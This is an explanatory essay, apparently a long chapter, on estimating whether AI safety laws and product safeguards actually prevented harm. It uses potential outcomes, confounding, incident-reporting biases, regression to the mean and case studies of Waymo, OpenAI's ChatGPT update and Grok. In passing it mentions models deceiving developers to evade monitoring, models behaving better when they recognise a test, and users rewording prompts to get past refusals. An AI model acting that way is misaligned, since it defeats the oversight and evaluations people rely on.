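# Estimating whether AI safety interventions prevented harm

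## What it means for an intervention to have prevented harm

Governments and companies have adopted many laws, policies and product safeguards to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. To judge whether one of them worked, we need to know whether harm fell because of it or would have fallen anyway. Economists and statisticians have studied such questions for decades, mostly in other fields, and much of what they learned applies here.

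Suppose a company's chatbot sometimes gives wrong advice about medicine doses, so the company adds a safeguard that sends dosage questions to a pharmacist's helpline. In the three months before the change, the company received 300 reports of users who took a wrong dose after asking the chatbot. In the three months after, it received 200. The company announces that its safeguard cut harm by a third.

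The safeguard is an intervention, meaning a law, company policy or product safeguard meant to reduce harm from AI. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and a reported incident is one that entered a record. Harm is the injury itself. An incident may involve no harm, as when a user spots the mistake before swallowing anything. Harm can go unrecorded, as when a user falls ill and never connects the illness with the chatbot. The number of reported incidents also depends on how many people used the chatbot and how many of them reported problems.

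Even with perfect records, the company would need one more number, the counterfactual: how many poisonings the same users would have had in the same three months without the safeguard. Write Y(1) for poisonings with the safeguard and Y(0) for poisonings without it. The effect of the safeguard is

Y(1) − Y(0)

and a negative result means that it prevented harm. If the reports are complete, Y(1) is 200. For Y(0) the company has used 300, the count from the previous quarter, and that is a guess. If the flu season had just ended and fewer people were taking medicine, Y(0) might have been 200, in which case the safeguard did nothing. If the chatbot was gaining users fast, Y(0) might have been 400, and the company is underselling its work. And if Y(0) was 150, the safeguard made things worse, perhaps because people who didn't want to ring a helpline guessed at the dose.

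Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. Nobody can observe both for the same unit, whether the unit is a person, a product or a country. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gave this difficulty its usual name, the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". One of Holland's examples is a fourth grader who spends a year in a new arithmetic programme. Her test score at the end is Y(1). Y(0), the score she would have earned in the standard programme, doesn't exist, so collecting more data on her year in the new programme can't produce it.

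Holland described two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to assume that the unit would have stayed the same without the intervention. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that it would otherwise have stayed dark, and is usually right unless the lamp had already been flickering by itself. The company's comparison of two quarters makes the same assumption, but harm could have changed between quarters without the intervention because the chatbot's user base changes and the chatbot is updated frequently.

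The other way is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single one. If some users get the safeguard and others don't, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to an alternative. The claim "The safeguard prevented 100 poisonings" is incomplete unless readers know whether the comparison is with no safeguard at all or with the warning label it replaced.

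### Four claims that sound alike

To claim that a safety measure prevented harm is to claim that incidents fell because of it. When a company or government says that a measure works, it may mean this, or it may mean only that the measure passed its tests, that people complied with it, or that incidents fell.

Test results are the easiest to produce. The company runs a thousand dosage questions through the chatbot and counts how often it refers the user to the helpline, but nobody in this test takes any medicine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks, which score a model's outputs on a fixed set of test items, from randomised trials, which assign people to different kinds of access to AI and measure the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) states that "a system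 is not yet an impact" and argues that most evaluation effort goes into models and very little into their consequences.

The people bound by a rule can comply with it fully without changing anything for anyone else. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of North Carolina's AI policies, points out that a public agency can meet every internal duty while the person affected by its decision never learns that AI played a part. If the rule was meant to let that person object, it has failed even though the agency complied.

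A fall in incidents at least concerns harm, but it compares two different periods. The claim that a safeguard prevented harm compares what happened in one period with what would have happened in that same period without the safeguard. Incidents can therefore fall even if the safeguard prevented none, or rise even though it prevented many. Suppose that poisonings rose from 300 to 350 after the safeguard was introduced, because the number of users had doubled, and would have reached 600 without it. The safeguard would then have prevented 250 poisonings.

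An intervention can also move harm instead of preventing it. Suppose the safeguard stops 100 poisonings among people relying on this chatbot, but 60 of those people put the same question to a rival product and take the same wrong dose. The company would record 100 cases prevented, but the true figure is 40. Economists call this shift of harm to another tool, place or time "displacement". Shifts in time are easy to miss. If a user meets a refusal on Monday and finds a wording that gets past it on Friday, a study that ends on Thursday will count the refusal as a success. Delay can still be useful, because the company may correct the dosage errors in the meantime and so prevent the postponed harm. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose harm Y includes, and over what period, before counting.

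### Identification, confounders and endogenous policy

Identification is the argument that a pattern in the data measures a causal effect. Any statistics package can compute the difference between two groups, but we need an identification argument to believe that this difference is the effect of the intervention.

Here is how it goes wrong. The company, short of helpline staff, switches the safeguard on only for users over 70. Afterwards the over-70s have 9 poisonings per 100,000 users and everyone else has 6, so the safeguard appears to do damage. But older people take more medicines, and without the safeguard they would have had 12. The observed gap is the sum of two parts:

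observed gap = effect on those who got the safeguard + gap that would have existed anyway

9 − 6 = (9 − 12) + (12 − 6)

The safeguard prevented 3 poisonings per 100,000, but a pre-existing gap of 6 hid the benefit. In potential-outcomes notation, that gap is the average Y(0) of the people who got the safeguard minus the average Y(0) of those who did not. Random assignment makes the gap zero on average. Without random assignment, a researcher has to argue that it is zero, or estimate it and subtract it.

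Age is a confounder in this example. A confounder distorts the estimate because it affects both the intervention and the harm, or because it changes when the intervention does. A new version of the chatbot released in the same week as the safeguard would also be a confounder, even if the timing was a coincidence.

The confounding that is hardest to remove comes from people's reasons for acting. A policy is endogenous if people adopt it because of the harm it is meant to reduce, or because they expect that harm. Most safety policies are endogenous. For example, companies add safeguards after bad months, and legislatures take up bills after deaths. This can bias estimates in either direction. If harm was already rising, it may keep rising after the policy takes effect, which makes the policy look useless. The policy can also look very effective if it follows an unusually bad month, because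 harm would have fallen anyway.

### The same problem in macroeconomics

Macroeconomists have long struggled with endogenous policy, meaning policy that responds to the economy it affects. In *Identification in Macroeconomics*, Nakamura and Steinsson (2018) observe that many of the field's main questions, including what monetary policy does to the economy, have stood since the Great Depression, and they blame the difficulty of identifying causal effects. The Federal Reserve steers short-term interest rates for the entire United States, so there is no second United States where it left rates alone. It also doesn't set rates at random. It employs hundreds of economists with doctorates to study every available figure, which makes its policy "as endogenous as it possibly can be".

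The working-paper version, Nakamura and Steinsson (2017), gives a simple example. In 2008 the Fed cut interest rates aggressively because it saw a severe downturn coming. A simple regression of changes in output on changes in interest rates could then suggest that rate cuts shrink the economy, when output was actually falling because of, among other things, the collapse in house prices that had led the Fed to cut. Similarly, if a chatbot company tightened its rules because its staff saw a wave of misuse coming, the tighter rules would appear to increase misuse.

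Controlling for whatever the policymaker was reacting to can easily fail, as Nakamura and Steinsson show. On 17 September 2001, before US markets reopened, the Fed responded to the terrorist attacks by lowering its target rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. A standard statistical model of the period contains variables such as output and inflation, none of which had moved yet. The model therefore treats the cut as unprompted and attributes any unusual weakness in the following months to the cut. Like the Fed, AI companies routinely act on information missing from researchers' datasets, since their safety teams read logs and complaints that outsiders never see.

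Sometimes it is hard to tell what caused an outcome because several possible causes happened to coincide. Between July 1936 and January 1937, the Fed announced a doubling of the reserves that banks had to hold, and from May 1937 to May 1938 industrial production fell by 33 percent. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in their monetary history of the United States, held the Fed responsible. But in 1937 a large bonus to veterans also ended, Social Security payroll taxes were widely collected for the first time, and there was serious labour unrest. Keynesian economists had earlier used the same recession to show that government budgets have a powerful effect on the economy.

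Progress is possible because policymakers have mixed motives. The Fed "does not roll dice", as Nakamura and Steinsson put it, so every rate change responds to something. But some of the reasons for a change, such as political pressure or a new chairman's stronger dislike of inflation, may have little to do with where output was heading. A rate change made for such a reason is closer to an experiment.

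Rambachan and Shephard (2019), in *A nonparametric dynamic causal model for macroeconometrics*, define potential outcomes for a single economy followed over time. The effect at a given date is the outcome under one whole path of policy minus the outcome under another. Their method for estimating this effect requires a long record and that each policy setting had some chance of occurring at every date. Their worked example uses 468 months of US data, from January 1969 to December 2007.

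The analogy with AI is weakest on data. Economic output is an imperfect measure, but statisticians have published it regularly for generations. Nakamura and Steinsson can chart industrial production back to 1925 and unemployment back to 1950. Nobody has a comparable series for harm from AI. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* says that data on impacts do not currently exist. That is an overstatement, but the existing data are still insufficient for a method that needs 468 months of them. Even for economists, long records don't settle every question. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, show that estimated responses to past policy surprises are enough to judge alternative choices about near-term interest rates, but that researchers must extrapolate with a model to judge more persistent changes. This limitation matters for AI because AI laws are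 usually meant to be persistent.

A company can test a safeguard by giving it to a random half of its users, whereas the Fed can't give half the country a different interest rate. Whether such a test helps depends on how common the harm is. If 300 poisonings are expected per quarter without the safeguard, and it prevents a third of them among the users who have it, there would be about 100 in that half and 150 in the other. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. If only 30 are expected, the counts would be around 10 and 15, a gap that chance often produces. Laws can seldom be randomly assigned, because they normally bind everyone in a place at once.

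That leaves three strategies economists use when they cannot run an experiment. To use narrative shocks, a researcher searches the documentary record for policy changes that officials made for reasons unrelated to the current or expected level of the outcome, then tracks what followed. To use regional variation, the researcher compares the change in places where a rule applied with the change in places where it did not. A synthetic control is an average of untreated places, weighted so that it matches the treated place before the rule took effect.

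### How little outcome evaluation exists

AI governance researchers have so far made little use of any of these. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to corporate codes of ethics, and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Some come with no measurement tools, and others track only inputs. The panel calls the evidence "thin" and lists effectiveness among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

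Much of the comparative work assesses only the text of the rules, sometimes deliberately. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) score the policies of seven countries and the European Union on what they provide on paper, and state that the scores do not estimate enforcement or outcomes. This is reasonable to measure, as long as readers don't take a high score to mean that a country is safer.

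AI governance lacks the large body of intervention studies that older policy fields have. *InterveneBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can design causal studies, draws on 744 empirical studies of policy interventions in nine fields, including health, education and the environment, each with its own identification strategy. For general-purpose AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how far risks can be mitigated in real-world conditions as an open question. It also reports a gap in the evidence on whether companies are keeping their voluntary commitments.

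## What incident counts can and cannot show

The company with the dosage chatbot counted 300 reports in one quarter and 200 in the next. Each of those numbers is the product of three others:

reported incidents = exposure × true rate × share reported

Exposure is how much people use the system, measured for example in conversations held or miles driven. The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and the share reported is the fraction of those incidents that enter a record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three quantities to explain why a rising count alone cannot show that a system has become more dangerous. A safeguard usually acts on the true rate, but the evaluator usually sees only the reported count, which is the product of all three.

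Suppose a chatbot company introduces a safeguard, and over the following year all three quantities change.

| | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 2 million | 2 |
| True incidents per million users | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Share reported | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 24 | 2.4 |

Reports rose by 140 percent although the risk to each user fell by 40 percent. Actual incidents also rose, from 50 to 60, because the number of users doubled. A journalist could therefore truthfully write that incidents were up even though the product was safer. If the rate would have stayed at 50 per million users without the safeguard, two million users would have had 100 incidents, so the safeguard prevented 40.

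Dividing by exposure doesn't fully correct the count here. Reports per million users rose from 10 to 12, so the adjusted figure still moves in the opposite direction from the true rate. An analyst who knows the exposure but not the share of incidents reported can still calculate a break-even point. The true rate fell if that share grew by a factor of more than 1.2, for example from 20 to just over 24 percent. The analyst then has to judge whether an increase of that size is plausible, which it is if the company added a "report a problem" button in the same release.

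The safeguard can also change the other two terms, exposure and the share of incidents reported. Some users leave when a chatbot becomes more cautious, which lowers exposure. A warning that explains what a dangerous answer looks like may both lower the true rate and raise the share reported, because users who recognize a dangerous answer also know to report it.

### Who finds AI incidents

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that relies heavily on news stories. In October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on them. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 of its incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found that the responsible organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24. Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators found the other 456. The paper points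 out that companies probably catch and fix some failures that never become public. If a company gets better at finding failures before journalists do, the public count can therefore fall even if just as many people are hurt.

The share of incidents reported also depends on how hard volunteers look. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, mention that the database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. This is a sensible way to collect more cases, but it means one energetic new contributor can make AI safety appear to be getting worse. According to Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, most of the top contributors come from civil society, and industry and government have both committed less to such databases than they have in older safety-critical fields.

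Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, whereas the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires that harm has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a chatbot tells 500 people the same wrong dose and a database records this as one incident, a safeguard that protects 499 of them still leaves the count at one.

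### Media reports and official collision reports

Researchers can check a media-based count against a mandatory one for only a few AI products, including driverless cars. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report each collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these official reports with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025.

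The two records are only weakly correlated. Over the period both cover, the database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions. The correlation was r = 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so one series could account for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Because news coverage takes time, the researchers also tried shifting the media series. The strongest correlation, at a shift of two months, was r = 0.199, still too weak to distinguish from chance.

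Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once using the media record and once using the official one. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 percent of months, when chance would have produced agreement in 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

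kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Using the media record to identify which phase California's driverless cars were in would have been about as accurate as guessing.

Some of this mismatch comes from a difference in scope. California's reports cover collisions by test vehicles in one state, while the database includes other jurisdictions and other kinds of event, including an allegation that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The low correlation means that an evaluator can't use this media count in place of the official one, but because the scopes differ, it doesn't prove that journalists are bad at noticing collisions in California.

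Abraham and colleagues nevertheless used the media record to test the effect of 17 events on driverless-car incidents: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. They standardised risk by expressing each month's value in standard deviations, a measure of how much the series normally varies, then compared the average for the six months before each event with the average for the six months after. They also corrected for the number of tests, because 17 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce about one false alarm.

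None of the 17 events had a statistically significant effect. Of the eight that the researchers expected to reduce risk, risk rose after four and fell after three. They call this null result informative, but the test could have missed almost any policy effect, because the database averaged only about 0.6 incidents a month, or fewer than four in each six-month window. Even a policy that ended driverless-car incidents altogether, taking the count from four to zero, would not have produced a significant result. By chance alone, with each incident equally likely to fall in either window, all four would fall in the same one an eighth of the time. That is too often to pass the usual significance threshold, even for a single test.

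### Why Cruise's suspension looked like a rise

One of the 17 events shows that the media record can show risk rising while collisions fall. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise suspended its driverless operations that month. Its collisions in the official record dropped from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, while risk for the sector in the media record rose by 0.37 standard deviations.

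The reporting equation helps explain the difference. Cruise's exposure collapsed, and its collisions fell with it. But the media series covers the whole sector, and Cruise's rival Waymo was expanding quickly. Its driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, according to company figures cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The share of incidents reported probably rose too. Abraham and colleagues attribute the apparent increase to a surge in media coverage after the accident.

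The increase of 0.37 standard deviations was also tiny. Judging by the variation in the raw monthly counts, it amounts to about a third of an incident a month, or two extra incidents in half a year. The corrected p-value was 0.705, so the data provide no evidence that the increase was due to anything but chance.

The official record is the better guide to Cruise's collisions, but because the cars stopped driving, it doesn't show that they became safer. Whether the suspension prevented harm depends on how Cruise's passengers travelled instead and how often those journeys ended in a crash.

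### Did TikTok's policy reduce deepfake harm?

For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people), Abraham and colleagues do report a success. They analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and tested the effects of 22 governance events, from a Texas election law in 2019 to the first prohibitions under the EU AI Act in 2025. After TikTok updated its policies in August 2020, their measure of risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (corrected p = 0.002). They conclude that early action by a platform worked but international declarations and broad laws did not, because these can't reach anonymous users of freely available software.

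The measure takes some explaining. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted the "stars" with which users bookmark a project, and halved the weight of old stars every 24 months. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention. A statistical model then predicted each month's incidents from these two series and a time trend, and the risk measure was

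excess risk = log(observed incidents / predicted incidents)

For each event, they compared the average in the three months before with the average in the three months after. For TikTok, the average fell from +0.05 to −1.73.

There are several reasons to doubt that TikTok's policy caused this decline. The most basic is that incidents were already rare. From July 2020 to February 2022, the database recorded about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month. If incidents arrive at random at that rate, a three-month period will have none about 40 percent of the time.

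The formula also fails for months with no incidents, because zero has no logarithm. An analyst has to substitute some small number, and the smaller it is, the larger the apparent fall in risk. Abraham and colleagues don't state how they handled this, although at 0.3 incidents a month about three months in four would have none. The substitution could also affect the p-value. Their test compares the gap between two averages with the scatter within each window. Three months in a row without incidents would have almost the same value and therefore almost no scatter, so they could look like overwhelming evidence of a fall in risk.

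The timing doesn't fit either. When the researchers used an algorithm to find breaks in the series, it placed the start of the low-risk period in July 2020, the month before TikTok's update. In a finer breakdown, they label the period from July 2020 to September 2021 "COVID-era suppression", which is a different explanation for the same fall. Raw incidents were also slightly more frequent during the low-risk period (0.3 a month) than before it (0.2), so risk fell only relative to what the model predicted from GitHub stars, searches and the passage of time.

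In the same test, measured risk rose by 1.77 standard deviations (corrected p = 0.006) after Facebook launched a contest in December 2019 to build better deepfake detectors. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest led people to discover more deepfakes. That may be right, but a change in discovery could then also explain the fall of 1.78 in the TikTok result. Taking the TikTok result at face value would mean also accepting that a detection contest increased deepfake harm.

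TikTok's policy may well have removed harmful videos from TikTok, but a worldwide database with about one deepfake incident a quarter can't show whether the policy worked.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They call the before-and-after comparisons descriptive evidence, and note that the interventions were not randomly assigned and that other events or existing trends may overlap with the windows. They warn that the database underrepresents minor incidents and early deepfakes, and gives a demonstration video the same weight as a multimillion-dollar fraud. They also warn that no adjustment can fully separate the 2023 surge from media excitement about generative AI. They write that no outside intervention has been shown to reduce deepfake risk "at a structural level", which is hard to reconcile with their claim about TikTok. They mainly conclude that statistical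 models of incident counts are inadequate by themselves, and that expert panels should interpret them.

Their most recent figures show how much the choice of denominator matters. From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period they identified. Yet adjusted risk was close to its historical average, because the GitHub projects had become much more popular. The researchers leave open whether risk per use had returned to normal or the projects' popularity had simply grown faster than the number of incidents. Stars are an imperfect measure of use, since leaving one takes a single click and many people who do so may never make a deepfake.

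### Regression to the mean

Even a complete and accurate count of incidents can mislead if people intervene because the count is high. Suppose ten chatbots each cause 20 poisonings a month on average. Monthly counts vary by chance, so the worst of the ten in a given month will typically have about 27. A regulator orders that chatbot's developer to install a safeguard. The next month, the chatbot will typically cause about 20 poisonings, a fall of roughly a quarter, even if the safeguard does nothing.

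This is regression to the mean: after an extreme value, the next one tends to be closer to the average, because the luck that helped to make the first value extreme usually doesn't repeat. In the simplest case,

expected next count = average + ρ × (this count − average)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between one month's count and the next. In the example ρ is zero, so the whole excess disappears. If bad months partly reflect lasting problems and ρ is 0.5, the expected count is 23.5, and half of the excess disappears without any help from the regulator. When ρ is close to 1, regression to the mean is hardly a concern.

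For driverless cars in the AI Incident Database, the forecasting model that Abraham and colleagues selected starts from four incidents in February 2025 and predicts 0.8 for March, about the long-run average. They describe "crisis-recovery cycles", in which risk rose after fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 and returned to baseline within 6 to 12 months, and they attribute the recoveries to the industry's sensitivity to regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity. Uber did suspend its testing after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, so this explanation is plausible. But incident counts would also have fallen after a chance peak without any such response, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

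Regression to the mean can also produce increases, which may help explain the odd result for Facebook. Measured deepfake risk was 1.42 standard deviations below average in the three months before the detection contest, so it was most likely to rise next whatever Facebook did.

One precaution is to measure the "before" rate over a long period that excludes the bad spell that prompted the action. In the example, a year of earlier data would have shown an average of 20 and no improvement. This works only if the underlying rate was stable. If it was rising, the old average is too low, and the safeguard will look less effective than it is. A better comparison, where one exists, is with chatbots that had an equally bad month and received no safeguard, because their incident counts should fall just as fast by chance alone.

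### How reporting duties change the count

Lawmakers often respond to AI incidents by requiring companies to report them. Reporting requirements can improve safety, but they also make the incident count a poor measure of whether safety improved. Suppose companies used to disclose one serious incident in ten, and a new law raises that to eight in ten. Reported incidents will rise eightfold if nothing else changes, and fourfold even if the law also halves the true rate.

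In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions with incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. These laws define incidents more narrowly than the public databases do, and their definitions vary more. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents" such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and infringements of fundamental rights. Companies will have between 2 and 15 days to report them, depending on the type of harm. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no long European data series yet. Once companies start filing reports in large numbers, the first year's total will mainly reflect how many of them have learned to comply.

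California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues note that these include some events in which nobody has been hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. More such reports could mean that models had become more deceptive, or that developers had become better at catching deception, which would be good news. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition, but an earlier version of the act tied incidents to thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The same events could produce several reports under California's definition and none under New York's earlier one.

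Duties can also lower the share of incidents that people report. Wei and Heim observe that people who fear a fine are less willing to report their own mistakes. A law that combines voluntary reporting with tougher penalties might therefore reduce the number of reports without making anyone safer.

In the United States, for example, a change in reporting rules should lower the incident count. Since 2021 NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. At first, the rule covered almost any physical contact, and several companies often had to report the same event. NHTSA warns that totals in some of its charts can exceed the number of crashes. From 16 June 2025 it set a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes of driverless vehicles, which FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025)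 puts at $1,000, and it stopped requiring most duplicate reports.

Teoh and colleagues illustrate how much such rules can change the number of incidents counted for the same driving. They started with 1,692 records filed under the old rules between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded events that had not happened on a public road, had not involved automated driving or were not crashes in the usual sense, such as a parking gate's arm striking a car. Of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 to the police.

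A naive before-and-after study of any safety measure introduced in mid-2025 would probably find a large fall in crash reports, because the reporting rules changed that June. Evaluators can best avoid this problem by choosing an outcome that the rule change didn't affect. Companies had to report injuries and airbag deployments both before and after the change, so those counts should be more comparable over time than the total. For a new law on chatbots, evaluators might use hospital admissions, which doctors record whether or not a developer has to file a report. Serious outcomes are rarer, however, so evaluators must accept a smaller sample to get a more consistent share of cases reported.

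### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes what most AI developers do not: the number of incidents together with a good measure of exposure. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77, which is 82 percent fewer. In the notation of potential outcomes, over those miles,

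Y(1) = 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182 crashes

Y(0) = 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023 crashes

and the difference is the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. With 182 crashes instead of one or two, luck is no longer a serious explanation for the gap.

The counterfactual is the average human driver covering the same distance in the same areas. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) describes the matching by vehicle type, road type and location. The human benchmark differs greatly by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Time of day also matters, but Waymo can't adjust for it because the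 available figures on human mileage are annual averages.

Waymo and human drivers also report different shares of their crashes. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, while NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. If NHTSA's estimate is right, the human rate without this correction is about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 74 percent lower, compared with 82 percent lower with the correction.

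Teoh and colleagues addressed the same problem by leaving the human figures unchanged and removing Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, they found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the injury result rests on only 14 Waymo crashes. Still, researchers outside the company used a different method and arrived at nearly the same percentage.

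The two studies differ more on how many crashes Waymo prevented. Teoh and colleagues put injury crashes at 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for humans, both less than half of Waymo's own figures. The ratio between the two rates is almost the same as in Waymo's figures, but the difference is 1.21 crashes per million miles instead of 3.10. Over 271.3 million miles, that would mean Waymo prevented about 330 injury crashes, not 841. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different years and a different mix of cities, but the percentage reduction is clearly more reliable than the total number of crashes prevented.

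The average human driver is only one reasonable comparison. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so, as Teoh and colleagues note, it represents how people drive rather than how well they could. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis may want that comparison. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi would prefer to know the crash rate of taxi drivers, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data on it.

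Comparing crashes per mile also assumes that each mile driven by a Waymo replaces one driven by a person. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which is one reason Waymo's injury rate is low. Having no occupants is a real benefit if the car would have been on the road anyway, but if robotaxis add traffic by driving around between passengers, the extra miles lead to crashes that would not otherwise have happened. Comparing crashes per passenger trip instead of per mile would account for this.

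The 82 percent is an estimate of the effect of replacing an average driver with Waymo's system. We can't tell from it whether any particular law, permit condition or software update made Waymo's cars safer.

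## Safeguards in a single product, and changes that happen together

The developer's own tests are the natural place to start when estimating whether one update made an AI product safer. In October 2025 OpenAI published an unusually full set of results after changing ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, concern suicide or self-harm, or involve a user who seems emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Its main claim is that answers falling short of the company's guidelines became 65 to 80 percent less common.

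OpenAI estimated how often the model broke the guidelines in real conversations. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 answers from new and old models. In each area, it used an automated grader to evaluate over 1,000 difficult test conversations.

| Fall in undesired answers | Real conversations | Clinicians' ratings | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 89% |
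| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 94% |

The last column follows from the scores OpenAI published. For psychosis and mania, acceptable answers rose from 27 to 92 percent, so undesired ones fell from 73 to 8 percent.

The estimates for psychosis and mania range from 39 to 89 percent, partly because the baselines differ. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline.

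The choice of test cases matters more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". Choosing cases this way helps find problems to fix, but it makes the scores a poor measure of improvement because of regression to the mean. Suppose two models are equally good, and each mishandles a random 10 percent of conversations. If the new model is tested on 1,000 conversations that the old one mishandled, it will handle about 900 of them well. The score rises from 0 to about 90 percent even though the new model is no better. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, and some of the gain is surely real, but the two largest numbers in the table come from these two tests. On two self-harm tests that predate the update, failures fell by 44 and 47 percent.

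The estimate from real conversations avoids this problem, but the relevant messages are rare. About 0.01 percent of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest would flag about 1,090 messages, of which only 8 percent would be genuine. A fall in bad answers to flagged messages would therefore mostly concern people who were not in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

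OpenAI also changed several things at once. It expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and began sending sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. A note from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025), shows that the company was testing this routing by 28 September, five days before it released the updated model. OpenAI's 65 percent figure for suicide and self-harm covers the period in which it introduced both the new model and the other safeguards, so nobody can tell how much of it was due to the model.

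### Why a better score is not yet less harm

Even a perfect measure of ChatGPT's answers would leave out what users did next, and OpenAI reports no outcomes for users and no randomised comparison. Suppose that 100 answers in a week break the guidelines: 90 fail to mention a helpline, and 10 encourage a delusion. If almost all the harm comes from those 10, an update that fixes 65 of the other 90 reduces violations by 65 percent but prevents almost no harm. Fixing the 10 would prevent most of the harm, even though violations would fall by only 10 percent.

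Some users may also take a cautious answer as a rejection and turn to another chatbot, where OpenAI can't see them. The inference is even weaker if models recognise tests, because they may behave better in a test than with a real user.

Researchers would therefore prefer to measure how a product behaves in actual use. They did this with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, when it began producing huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people. But so much changed within two weeks that it is hard to say why the number of pictures fell.

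### What happened to Grok in January 2026

People can use Grok in three places. On the social network X, which has the same owner as Grok, anyone can tag the @Grok account in a public thread, and its reply, including any picture, is public too. X also has a private Grok chatbot, and xAI runs a separate Grok app and website.

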